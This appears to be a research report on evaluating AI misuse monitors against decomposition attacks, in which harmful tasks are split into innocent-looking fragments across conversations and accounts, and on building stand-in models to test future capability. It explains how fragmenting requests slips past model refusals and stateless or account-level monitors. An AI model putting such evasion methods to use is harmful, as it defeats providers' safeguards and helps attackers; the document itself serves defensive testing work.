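# Testing misuse monitoring against split requests with stand-ins for stronger models

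## Split requests, monitoring and stand-in models

Misuse monitoring is how an AI provider looks for people who want its models' help with something harmful. It backs up the training that teaches language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to refuse requests such as how to build a weapon. The monitor is separate software, often another language model, that reads users' exchanges with the model and flags or blocks what looks dangerous. Both safeguards work best against someone who asks outright. An attacker can instead split the task into requests that each seem acceptable, then combine the answers where the provider can't see them.

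Whether monitoring catches an attacker who splits up requests may depend on how much knowledge the model has. Developers keep building models with more knowledge, so they have reason to find out in advance whether their current monitors would still work. One way is to alter a current model so that it provides roughly as much help as a stronger one would, have testers play the attacker, and count how often the monitors catch them.

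### How a split request gets through

Decomposition means splitting a harmful task into requests that each look acceptable and combining the answers. Each of those requests is a fragment.

In an invented example, a town's baking contest lends every entrant a cooking assistant, and the organisers set one rule, that the assistant must not help anyone copy last year's winning cake. One entrant asks for the recipe and the assistant refuses. She then asks, on different days, how to keep a sponge moist overnight, how to stop whipped cream from sinking in warm weather, and how to get a mirror shine on a chocolate glaze. Half the other entrants have the same problems and ask the same questions. She uses the answers and some skill of her own to bake a copy of the cake.

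*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) formally defines a split request as a set of requests that together accomplish a forbidden goal that no single one accomplishes alone. In the collection of attacks the paper builds on, tasks have three to thirteen fragments, with a median of seven.

A stateless monitor judges each request or exchange alone, so it can't reliably distinguish the cheat's question about cream from an honest baker's. The honest baker's question is a matched benign request, meaning an ordinary user's request for the same help that a fragment seeks, and it may be word for word the same. Blocking it stops both bakers. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that better classification of the current request cannot remove this ambiguity, because the two bakers differ in what they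 do with the answer.

Models' own refusals have the same weakness. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) wrote harmful biology questions that models with safeguards usually refuse, then had a weaker model split them into fragments. GPT-5 answered about 1% of the questions when asked directly and 48.3% of the fragments.

An attacker can use a second model to split a task and combine the answers. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed that a weak model without safeguards and a strong model with them can together complete tasks that neither reliably completes alone. Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus jointly produced code with a deliberate security flaw in 43% of attempts. Either model alone did so in at most about 3%.

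That comparison with the weak model alone matters for any test, because the assistant does no damage by giving an attacker a recipe they could have found in a library. The quantity of interest is uplift, which is the attacker's success with the protected model minus the success possible without it. "Protected model" here means the model together with its refusals and monitors.

### What a provider can watch, and when

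A stateful monitor keeps evidence from earlier requests and judges those requests together. How much it can catch depends on the span of requests it covers, and a provider has four spans to choose from.

The narrowest scope for monitoring is one exchange, a request and its answer. Conversation-level monitoring judges all the turns of one conversation together. It would have caught the baker if she had asked all her questions in one chat, but she split them across several. Account-level monitoring judges all the conversations of one account together, including her question about sponge last Tuesday and her question about glaze today. If she also uses her cousins' accounts, her own account contains only some of her questions, and the provider needs cross-account monitoring, which judges related requests from different accounts together.

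Monitoring across the widest span depends on linkage, the provider's ability to tell that several accounts or requests belong to one actor. Timing, payment details, routing and similar wording can all be evidence of a link, and sometimes the evidence is strong. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) cites a campaign, disclosed by Anthropic, that ran more than 151 million exchanges in three months through more than 3,500 accounts, all using one fixed prompt. That campaign aimed to copy the model, not to build a weapon, and a campaign of that size is easier to notice than someone asking a handful of questions.

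Sun and colleagues point out that weak linkage can lead a provider to miss an attack by treating one attacker as several customers, or to mistake several innocent customers for one attacker. The severity of the problem depends on how much the fragments have in common. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a cross-account monitor on the premise that fragments of an attack share subtle features because they serve the same goal, even when the attacker disguises each one. Sun and colleagues study the harder case, in which honest users request the same pieces as the attacker.

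Monitoring over any wider span must therefore also be judged by its false-positive rate, the share of benign requests, conversations or accounts that a monitor wrongly flags. What counts as an acceptable rate depends on which of these units is being counted. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of benign requests and its errors are independent, an honest customer who sends 100 requests has a 63% chance of at least one false flag, which would be an intolerable false-positive rate for accounts.

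Timing is a separate choice from span. A monitor that blocks in real time has to decide before the answer goes out, or before an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) takes its next step. Pramod and colleagues credit a monitor only if its first flag falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal, because nobody can take back stolen data after that. Knowledge can't be taken back either, so closing the baker's account is too late once she has read the answer about glaze.

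Offline review means searching stored usage for misuse after the answers have gone out. It can't stop those answers, but it allows more time for analysis. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues note that regrouping all stored transcripts for each new request would take far too much computation in live traffic, because the work grows with the square of the number of transcripts. A weekly search doesn't have to keep up with live requests. They also describe a case in which attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about thirty victims, while outside software split the operation into small, innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic identified the misuse later by combining evidence from separate sessions.

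Offline review can still prevent harm if the attacker has not finished. A weekly search has several chances to stop an attacker who needs two months of questions, but no chance to stop one who needs only an afternoon. The number of fragments therefore matters as much for offline review as for live blocking.

### The central hypothesis

Suppose the contest replaces its assistant with one that knows far more about baking. The old assistant suggested chilling the bowl when asked about sinking cream. The new one gives the proportion of gelatine to use, warns that it will make the cream heavier, and names a sponge that can support it. The baker no longer needs to ask the separate question they had planned about the sponge.

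The general hypothesis is that a more knowledgeable model puts more useful content into each answer, so the attacker needs fewer fragments to reach the same result. Fewer fragments take less time and fewer accounts, and they leave less evidence for a stateful monitor to add up. If the contest's monitor raises an alarm at the fifth suspicious question from one account, it catches a baker who needs eight questions but misses one who needs four. An unchanged monitor would therefore become less effective as the model improves.

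*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to calculate how richer answers could reduce the number of fragments an attacker needs. Its measure, leakage, is how far a set of answers moves an attacker towards a forbidden conclusion. If no single answer can leak more than ε, then k answers leak at most kε, plus a term for the dependence between answers. Where that term is zero, an attacker who needs a total leakage of L must send at least L/ε fragments. For a task that needs 12 units, raising the ceiling per answer from 2 units to 4 lowers the minimum from six fragments to three. A real attacker may need many more than the minimum, and a higher ceiling does not mean that the typical answer leaks close to that amount.

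In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the closest test of the first step. One fixed model split each of 600 harmful goals into five questions and later combined the answers, while the model that answered the questions varied. Four language models compared pairs of combined results for the same goal, each picking the one that gave more practical help. Within the Qwen3 family (0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the usual measure of a model's size) and the Gemma3 family (1 to 27 billion), the larger models' answers often combined into the more useful result.

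They also prove a bound that explains why this might happen. Let R* be the chance that answers drawn from the same distribution as the training data would combine into something forbidden, and R the same chance for the model's own answers. The two differ by at most √(kΔ/2), where k is the number of fragments and Δ measures how imperfectly the model imitates that distribution. Larger models usually have a smaller Δ, so their R is confined to a narrower range around R*. But if the training data lacks the ingredients, R* is low and better imitation adds no danger.

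There is decent evidence that more knowledgeable models give more help per fragment, but the models within a family may differ in more than size, the judges were not human experts, and some pairs of judges agreed poorly. There is less evidence that an attacker with a better model needs fewer fragments. Liao and colleagues always used five, so their experiment cannot show whether three would have been enough with a better model.

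### Reasons it might fail

A stronger model may also be more likely to recognise what a question is for and refuse to answer. In the same experiment, full refusals rose with model size in both families, from 0.2% to 1.2% of answers in Qwen3 and from 1.9% to 5.4% in Gemma3. DeepSeek-Chat refused 11% of the fragments outright, and its answers were less useful to the attacker, presumably because the combining model had less material to combine. *Magnet* (2026), a study of misuse spread over several sessions, likewise reports that for some models splitting the task did not meaningfully raise the attacker's success.

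Refusals offer limited protection for two reasons. First, many are partial, and a partial refusal can still include the useful part of an answer. GPT-5.2 fully refused only 1.8% of the fragments and partly refused 19%, and its answers remained competitive with those of the other models. Second, a model can judge only the text it is given, and better judgement helps little when an honest user might have asked the same question. In *Magnet*'s comparison, models refused less often when each fragment went to a fresh session than when all the fragments arrived in one conversation.

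Richer answers may also be easier to flag for a monitor that reads answers as well as questions. When an assistant volunteers the gelatine, the weight and the sponge, its answer looks much more like the forbidden recipe. It is still unclear how strong this effect is. The monitoring models that Liao and colleagues tested received only the text of the questions.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues found that the more finely they split a task, the more the fragments resembled benign requests. An attacker who uses fewer fragments has to ask for more in each one, and these larger requests may stand out. In their experiments, attacks on a fixed model were also less successful when the task was split less finely. A better model may reduce that disadvantage but won't necessarily eliminate it.

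These effects work in opposite directions, and their sizes probably differ between monitors, so argument alone can't establish the net effect. Shorter attacks could most weaken a cross-account monitor that depends on repetition, but they may help one that reads each answer closely.

### Why use a stand-in

Developers should test the stronger model itself when it is ready, but by then it is too late to put some remedies in place before the planned release. Cross-account monitoring needs stored histories, rules on privacy and retention, and thresholds calibrated on real traffic. A provider that discovers these needs only when the model is ready must either delay the release or go ahead without them.

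Testers need a stand-in model because the hypothesis concerns answers that the present model cannot give. A stand-in is a present model that has been altered, or supplied with material, to approximate the harmful knowledge of a stronger future model. Testers need a helpful-only version, which has no refusal training, to measure what help the model can give, and a protected version to measure how much of that help gets past the refusals and monitors. They can then run the same attackers, with the same budget and number of accounts, against the present model and the stand-in to see what the extra knowledge changes.

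*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, sets out similar reasoning for existing systems. Developers try to misuse their own protected model, without causing real harm, and see how far they get. If they succeed, the safeguards need work, but failure is weaker evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, because a real attacker may put in much more effort.

Using a stand-in also weakens the test, because it copies the future model's knowledge but not whatever else would come with greater strength. That could include a better ability to recognize when a harmless question serves a harmful end. A stand-in that gets past the monitors may therefore overstate the danger if the real model would have refused, or understate it if the real model has knowledge that nobody thought to give the stand-in.

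## Fixing the attacker, the monitor and the measures

The claim that the contest's monitor catches cheats is almost impossible to disprove unless the organisers settle the details of the test before anyone starts. Otherwise, if a tester gets a copied cake past the monitor, they can reply that she had too many accounts, or that a human reviewer would have noticed her the following week.

A testable claim would be more specific. It might concern an amateur baker with two weeks, £200, three accounts, ten retries and a mediocre recipe program of her own. The claim could be that the contest's assistant raises her chance of copying the cake by at most five percentage points over what she could manage without it, and that the monitor wrongly suspends at most one in 10,000 honest entrants in the same two weeks. If testers in her position gain twenty points, the claim is false, however "catches" is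 defined.

*Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, a five-step plan from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), starts the same way. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) applies the plan to an imaginary developer, who first has to describe the attacker and the harm in detail.

### Trying to misuse one's own system

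*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, from Google DeepMind, makes a case for developers trying to misuse their own systems. The reasoning is that if a developer's testers cannot cause even a harmless proxy for a harm, an outsider cannot cause the harm itself. The paper itself calls this inference naive, since real attackers may try harder.

The paper's remedy is to give the testers advantages. They can have full knowledge of the safeguards, or the developer can loosen the monitor's thresholds so that it flags less readily. The paper also recommends separating the testers from the people who built the safeguards, since the two groups may otherwise share blind spots. These steps help, but nobody knows how many extra months of trying would help an attacker as much as having read the monitor's rules. When well-informed testers fail, that supports a claim about attackers up to some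 level of effort, and the claim should state that level.

In the paper, a test begins with the developer's argument that the safeguards are adequate. Testers pick an assumption the argument depends on and look for cases where it fails. The developer then decides whether the argument still holds or the safeguards need repair. For split requests, the assumption might be that the monitor will flag an account before its owner has asked for enough to copy the cake. Testers need a target this narrow because, if they are told only to break the system, they will probably take the easiest way in, which may not involve splitting requests.

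### The attacker's means

Clymer and colleagues define their attacker as a novice who has little or no experience in the field, has less than $30,000 and spends more than two weeks on the attempt. These figures are illustrative, but a developer needs some figures to decide whom to recruit as testers and what they may buy. Clymer and colleagues want testers who are more competent than the average novice, are paid well for succeeding and have no competing interest, such as shares in the company. Each tester's result is a curve that relates the hours spent evading the safeguards to the number of harmful requests fulfilled.

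One of their simplifying assumptions does not suit split requests. They assume that the attacker sends the same requests in the same order as to an unprotected model, and only takes longer to get them through. But splitting a task changes the requests. Testers must therefore be free to plan their own fragments, and to plan again when they move from the present model to the stand-in. If the number of questions were fixed, the test could not show whether testers need fewer with the stand-in.

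The attacker's other models help with splitting and combining, and they also set the baseline for uplift. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues use as their baseline the share of harmful tasks that a weak model without safeguards completes alone. If someone later releases a better free model, that share rises and the uplift may shrink, even though the monitor has not improved. The claim should therefore name the attacker's other models and give a date. It should also state a limit on the attacker's use of the protected model, which Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues set at twelve calls per task.

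The number of accounts an attacker has can by itself determine a test's result. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues assume that the provider can trace every request to one user, whereas Brown, Bhargav and colleagues let the attacker open any number of accounts. The same monitor could do well under the first assumption and fail under the second.

Retries have a similar effect. If an attack has a 10% chance of getting through and each try is independent, ten tries give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. Real tries are not independent, and an attacker who sees which question the monitor blocked can learn from it, so the claim must also specify what the attacker sees after a flag. Sun and colleagues count retries, accounts, time and money over a whole campaign, meaning one complete run by an attacker against a declared target. Under that rule, testers cannot reset their budget by starting again.

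### The harmful outcome

Testers also need a rule for deciding when an attack has succeeded. They could count it as a success once the attacker has every answer it needs, or only once the attacker uses those answers to complete the task. The first rule is more cautious because the monitor gets no credit when an attacker obtains the answers but fails at the task. The second is closer to measuring the actual harm, but its results depend on the attacker's skill as well as the monitor's performance.

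Many answers are only partly helpful, so Clymer and colleagues grade each one from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would have given without its safeguards. This works for a single model but could mislead in a comparison with a stand-in, because a score of 1 represents a different amount of help for each model. A stronger model's answer graded 0.5 may be more useful than a weaker model's answer graded 1. Both models' answers therefore need to be graded on the same fixed scale.

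### The monitor and what follows a flag

Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor by which part of the exchange it receives, how often it evaluates, and how it turns its input into a suspicion score. The provider also sets a threshold above which a score counts as a flag. A stateful monitor needs further settings for how long it keeps old requests and how it links accounts.

The developer should fix the attacker, the monitor and the measures before the test. A threshold chosen after looking at the results will fit those particular attacks and may do worse on the next ones. The developer should also keep the same threshold when comparing a stand-in with the present model. Otherwise, it will be unclear whether the stand-in's extra knowledge or the new threshold changed the outcome.

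A flag has no effect until the developer acts on it. Clymer and colleagues' imaginary developer blocks harmful answers at once, temporarily suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, and then warns the user before banning the account. In the worst cases, a person reviews the record and reports the user to the authorities. Each response has its own delay. If the monitor flags the baker on Monday and a reviewer opens her file on Thursday, she can keep asking questions for three more days.

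Real bans would also disrupt the test, since testers would spend their time opening accounts. Clymer and colleagues therefore simulate bans in the main test. They tell testers when they would have lost an account and add the time needed to get a new one to the testers' score. A separate team measures how long that takes. With an account-level monitor, the tester should also continue under a fresh account after each simulated ban. Otherwise the monitor keeps evidence that would have stayed with the old account after a real ban.

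### What to measure

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Attack success | Share of attack attempts that reach the harmful outcome |
| Recall | Share of attacks that the monitor flags at any point |
| Detection before completion | Share of attacks that the monitor flags early enough for the provider to stop them |
| False-positive rate | Share of benign requests, conversations or accounts that the monitor wrongly flags |
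| Precision | Share of all flags that point to a real attack |

Recall and attack success need not add up to 100%. Suppose testers make 100 attempts to copy the cake. The monitor flags 80 of them, but 30 of those flags come after the tester has all her answers, and she goes on to bake the cake. Of the 20 it misses, 12 succeed and 8 fail for lack of skill. Recall is 80%, detection before completion is 50% and attack success is 42%. A developer who reported only recall would make the monitor look much better than it is. Pramod and colleagues guard against this by dividing recall into early, timely and late flags.

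Brown, Bhargav and colleagues use a finer measure, time-to-detect, which is the number of turns the attacker takes before the monitor flags a harmful one. An attack that the monitor misses counts at its full length. This is reasonable for comparing monitors on the same attacks, but risky for comparing a present model with a stand-in. If the baker needs eight questions with the old assistant and four with the new one, a complete miss scores eight with the old and four with the new, so the monitor seems to have become faster even though it missed both attacks. A safer measure is the share of the task that the attacker has completed by the first flag.

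### What counts as one

Suppose an attacker sends 40 questions through four accounts, ten from each, and the monitor flags two questions, both from the same account. It has caught 5% of the requests, 25% of the accounts and 100% of the campaigns. All three figures are correct, but none measures whether she succeeded. She may carry on with the other three accounts, or one of the two blocked answers may have been essential.

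Brown, Bhargav and colleagues count a campaign as caught if the monitor denies any harmful request in it, and they calculate the false-positive rate over benign conversations. Each choice is defensible, because an attacker works in campaigns and an honest user notices a refusal in a conversation. But the two rates have different units, so they can't be used directly to calculate how many flagged accounts belong to attackers. That calculation requires both rates per account, ideally over the same period, because a monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of accounts each week can wrongly flag far more than 0.1% of them over a year.

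Counting the people escalated for investigation can also expose problems that a summary score hides. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a benchmark for detecting malicious employees in simulated company records, reports two models with the same F1 score, a combination of precision and recall, of 0.80. One model escalated three people and the other escalated forty-one.

### Two kinds of benign traffic

Testers need honest users to measure false positives, and the choice of users can make a monitor look good or bad. If every honest entrant in the test asks about bread, the monitor can do well by flagging any mention of chocolate glaze. In a contest where half the entrants are making glazed cakes, that monitor would wrongly flag many honest people. The test therefore needs matched benign requests for the same help as the fragments.

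The test also needs requests unrelated to the forbidden task, because most real traffic is unrelated to it. A test with only matched requests would greatly exaggerate the number of false alarms. It would also miss odd mistakes the monitor makes on common topics such as bread, and these could produce many flags because so many people ask about those topics.

A single average over matched and unrelated honest requests is not enough, because it can hide a high block rate on the matched ones. Suppose 2% of honest requests are matched, and the monitor blocks 20% of those and 0.1% of the rest. It then blocks about 0.5% of honest requests overall, which sounds tolerable, but it blocks one in five honest questions about glaze. Sun and colleagues, whose study relies on matched requests, therefore set separate limits of 1% for matched requests and 0.5% for unrelated ones.

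Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured how much the mix matters in a related problem: detecting agents that have followed instructions planted by an outsider, rather than users with bad intentions. They kept attacks at 2% of sessions and changed only the share of harmless sessions that resembled attacks. The same detector's precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%.

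Matching single requests is not enough for a stateful monitor either, because the monitor evaluates histories. The test also needs honest accounts with realistic histories, including some that look a lot like the cheat's. A professional pastry cook, for example, might ask about sponge, cream and glaze in the same week.

### When attackers are rare

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, 10 of which belong to attackers. Its monitor has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, both counted per account. It flags 8 of the attackers' accounts and about 1,000 of the 999,990 honest ones. Precision is therefore 8 out of 1,008, a little under 0.8%, with about 125 false flags for every true one.

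The general formula is

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F),

where π is the share of accounts that belong to attackers (the base rate), R is recall and F is the false-positive rate. When π is tiny, even a very small F produces most of the flags. Forgetting this is the base-rate fallacy.

Test sets contain so many attacks that they tend to understate the ratio of false alerts to true ones. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues examined, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. One of their own detectors scored a random attack above a random harmless session about 88% of the time, but when attacks were 2% of sessions, it raised twelve false alerts for every true one.

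*PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict misbehaviour by models, adjusts precision for how rare misbehaviour is, but uses a base rate of 8%. At that rate, the imaginary provider's monitor would have a precision of nearly 99%. Pramod and colleagues allow false positives on up to 10% of benign transcripts, which is workable for comparing monitors on a benchmark. The same limit applied to a million accounts would permit 100,000 false flags.

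No provider knows how many attackers it has. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which is about fraudulent calls, recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates. For the imaginary provider, the same monitor would have a precision of about 7% with 100 attackers and about 44% with 1,000.

To reach 50% precision with only 10 attackers and the same recall, the provider would need to cut false flags from about 1,000 to 8, a false-positive rate of 0.0008%. By a standard rule of thumb, a monitor that flags none of n honest accounts has a true false-positive rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 honest accounts without a single false flag, and 0.0008% takes about 375,000.

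Human review is still feasible at these numbers. If a reviewer spends 20 minutes on each of the 1,008 flagged accounts, reviewing them all takes 336 hours, or a little over eight working weeks for one person. If an attacker needs two weeks, the provider would want at least five reviewers, or a good way of deciding which accounts to review first.

The reviewers will make mistakes too, especially if the questions they review are ones that honest customers also ask. Suppose they recognise 6 of the 8 attackers and wrongly confirm 1% of the honest accounts as attackers. The provider then bans 16 accounts, 10 of which belong to honest people. A test of the whole system should include the reviewers, with their real workload and time limits, rather than count every flagged attacker as caught.

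Automatic bans are much harder to justify. At 0.8% precision, the provider would ban about 125 honest customers for each attacker, who may just open another account. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* argues that the precision needed depends on the burden of the response and the harm it prevents. It gives the example of a bank, which might accept more false alarms for a callback before a large transfer than for blocking routine calls. A model provider could likewise withhold one sensitive kind of answer until a person has reviewed the account. If the possible harm is from a weapon, delaying a thousand honest customers for a day may be justified, but permanently banning them on the monitor's score alone probably is not.

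## Building a stand-in model and checking it

A developer should keep the attacker, the monitor and the measures the same between runs of the test and change only the model's knowledge. The organisers of the baking contest have this year's assistant and want to know whether their monitor would work on next year's. They can teach this year's assistant more about baking, but most ways of doing so also change something else, such as how readily it answers or how it writes. If the monitor then misses more cheats, the organisers can't tell which change caused it.

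### Separating knowledge from willingness

How often a model refuses is the easiest thing to change by accident. Suppose a cheat has 100 questions, and this year's assistant can usefully answer 60 of them. It refuses half of her questions, whether or not it can answer them, so she gets 30 useful answers. The organisers build a stand-in that can usefully answer 80, but the extra training also removes its refusals, so she gets all 80. With the refusals still in place, the new knowledge would have raised her total only to 40, but it appears to account for the whole rise to 80.

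To avoid this mistake, testers can run four versions of the assistant and count the useful answers from each:

| | Refuses as before | Helpful-only |
|---|---|---|
| This year's knowledge | 30 | 60 |
| Added knowledge | 40 | 80 |

The effect of knowledge is the difference between the rows, and the effect of willingness is the difference between the columns. The organisers mistakenly compared the top-left cell with the bottom-right cell, which differ in both knowledge and willingness.

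OpenAI has published results that could be misread in the same way. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) removed the refusals from gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download, and trained it further on biology. On a set of long written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, even though it had relevant knowledge. The altered model scored above the 20% that the team estimated for a human expert. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gains in biology to the removal of refusals and to a web-browsing tool.

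Refusals can also hide knowledge that a developer believes it has removed. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), researchers removed some of the models' parameters, after which the models declined almost every request involving harmful content, even requests to explain the harm. The researchers had to get past those refusals to tell whether the models had lost the underlying ability.

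Scoring has to distinguish refusals from claims of inability. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) counts an answer as a refusal if the model declines on safety grounds or without giving a reason, but not if it only claims inability. An answer can do both, so the paper reports the overlap. A simple search for phrases such as "I cannot" would count both as refusals, so a stand-in with more knowledge might seem to refuse less often only because it claims inability less often.

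Liao and colleagues caution that a low refusal rate means only that the attacker has more material to combine. It doesn't show that the answers are useful.

### Five kinds of stand-in

| Stand-in | What it simulates | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | A model that does not refuse | New knowledge |
| Model with extra training on the domain | Knowledge the model has absorbed | Better reasoning, and perhaps its old refusals |
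| Model with a restricted document store | Facts the model can state on request | Skill in combining and applying them |
| Present frontier model against an older monitor | A real step in every ability | The monitor the developer will actually use |
| Model taught an invented domain | Knowledge available nowhere else | What monitors and models already know about real dangers |

A helpful-only model gives a rough upper bound on what an attacker could get from the present model. Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of o3, a stronger OpenAI model of the time, to estimate the most someone could achieve by evading refusals or splitting requests. A helpful-only model can't simulate next year's assistant by itself, because it has no more knowledge than this year's.

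Fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller body of text, can add knowledge that the model can then use in its own words. But it may also weaken refusals and other safeguards, even when the text is harmless. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested a safeguard that scrambles a model's processing of dangerous biology, and the safeguard quickly failed after fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text. A developer who fine-tunes a stand-in should therefore expect to train the refusals back in.

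With a document store, the model looks up relevant passages when it receives a question and uses them in its answer, without any change to its weights. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, some on text without documents about hazardous biology. They wrote 1,000 questions that a layperson could easily answer if given the right passage. Even the models trained without those documents did well when given the passage. This is good evidence that a store can supply missing facts, but much weaker evidence that a model could draw on ten documents to work out why an experiment had failed, because each question needed only one passage.

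The testers and any second model they use must not have access to the store. If they could search it themselves, the protected model would add little. The monitor shouldn't see the retrieved passages either. Next year's assistant will have its knowledge in its weights, so its monitor will read only questions and answers. A test monitor that also reads a page headed "Last year's winning cake" has an unfair advantage.

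A developer can avoid simulating a stronger model by testing a current frontier model against an older monitor. The newer model reasons, plans and refuses as a stronger model would, and the monitor dates from a time when models knew less. But the developer must check that the older monitor is actually weaker. Pramod and colleagues compared nine models as monitors of split requests, measuring the chance that each would score a random attack above a random harmless record. Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, scored 0.968 when it could read the whole history, the same as the newer Qwen3.6. When each saw only single messages, the older model was slightly behind, at 0.904 against 0.927. On that benchmark, a stateful monitor two years out of date might be no weaker than a current one, which would leave no gap to test. Even where there is a gap, it reflects the last step in model ability, and the next may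 be larger or different in kind.

The fifth option is to make up a subject. The organisers could invent a flour called velm, write articles about how it behaves, and forbid help with one particular velm cake. For example, velm might turn grey in a copper bowl and rise only if the dough has rested in brine. Only the stand-in learns these facts. The cheat can't find them in a library, so almost everything she learns about velm must come from the assistant.

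Language models can learn invented facts well enough to use them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned a model on thousands of synthetic documents that all assumed a false claim, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. They then tested it on tasks that never mentioned the claim, such as programming a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Models trained on the documents generally applied the false facts in these tasks and defended them when a second model argued back. Models that had only read the facts in their instructions also used them, but often abandoned them when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports the same weakness even in models trained to accept facts supplied in this way. Document training is the safer choice for velm because a cheat may well question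 the assistant over several turns.

The invented facts should add to what the model knows rather than contradict it. One model from Slocum and colleagues used a false law of gravity to solve physics problems, but correctly called the law false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. An invented type of flour is less likely to cause this problem than an invented law of physics.

The drawback of an invented domain is that the monitor starts with no knowledge of it. Without information about velm, the monitor can't identify a question about brine as suspicious, whereas a monitor for real weapons may already have a good deal of relevant knowledge. The organisers can describe the forbidden cake to the monitor, but then their result depends on how much detail they give. They must also invent honest velm bakers and teach the assistant when to refuse.

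### How much difference added data makes

The study by Wallace and colleagues is close to a trial of a stand-in, though they did not design it as one. They gave a weaker model, gpt-oss, every advantage they could and compared it with a stronger one, o3. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the others. On a further set of tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the two models scored about the same on average.

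Troubleshooting was harder to add. Even after training on data aimed specifically at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the model still fell short of human experts. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The model had never refused those tasks, so refusals were not hiding any ability, and most of its failures were general ones such as managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches. No version scored higher than o3. A stand-in made this way might imitate a stronger model's knowledge of biology fairly well but barely match its skill at long computer tasks.

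Studies of data filtering instead train a model without some body of knowledge, then measure how much fine-tuning is needed to restore it. Their estimates vary widely. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training text of a model with about a billion parameters. Fine-tuning on roughly 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of medical papers was then enough for the model to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which had 6.9 billion parameters, resisted fine-tuning on up to 305 million tokens of biology text.

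The two studies differ in model size, subject and method, so the gap has more than one cause. One important cause is probably the difference in what they measured. Glarou and Jaggi's figure is for text prediction, and a model can get better at predicting a medical paper just by learning how doctors write. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their models could answer questions. A developer who measured only text prediction might stop training too soon, when the stand-in has learned medical writing style but little medicine.

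The computing needed to restore filtered knowledge is often cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences instead of words. Fine-tuning on the missing data restored the lost performance for about $80 of computing time, even in the largest model. They estimate that the computing for a single fine-tuning run like O'Brien and colleagues' costs about $50.

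All of these filtering experiments restore something that a model of the same size would have learned anyway. A stand-in is meant to go further than present models do, and there may be no text from which to learn the extra part. For example, a stronger assistant might work out from general chemistry why a glaze clouds over, but the stand-in can't learn this from documents if nobody has written it down.

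Filtering suggests another way to set up the comparison. A developer could remove knowledge from the present model instead of adding it, then treat the reduced model as "today's" and the full model as the future one. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, built models that make this possible. During training, they steered text on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and one programming language into separate small modules, each of which they could later turn off. With a module off, the model performed much like one that had never seen that module's text.

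The results are given as compute ratios. A ratio of 0.6 on a topic means that the model predicts text on that topic as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. In a trial on children's stories, topics with their module on averaged 0.95, and one topic with its module off scored 0.61, while the ratio on all the other stories stayed at 0.94. The versions with the module on and off are a nearly ideal pair for a monitoring test, since they share almost everything except knowledge of that topic. But the largest of these models had 5 billion parameters, which is small for an assistant, and the results are for text prediction. A developer would also need to plan the modules before training began.

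Developers could check any of these methods by building a stand-in for this year's model from last year's, running the monitoring test on both the stand-in and the actual model, and seeing whether the detection rates are roughly the same. Wallace and colleagues' comparison with o3 comes close to this, but it covers what the models could do, not whether a monitor would have caught anyone using them. A large mismatch would be a good reason not to rely on a method, though a match would not guarantee that it works for the next model.

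### Checks on the stand-in

A developer first needs to know that the stand-in gives better answers to fragments, and quiz scores are poor evidence of that. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest of four answers scored 46% on a widely used biology quiz, where random guessing would score 25%. They also trained filtered models on biology documents that were deliberately wrong, and the models' scores often went up. The researchers suspect that biological-sounding text helped the models exploit quirks in the questions. A developer who judged a stand-in by such a quiz could conclude that worthless training had worked.

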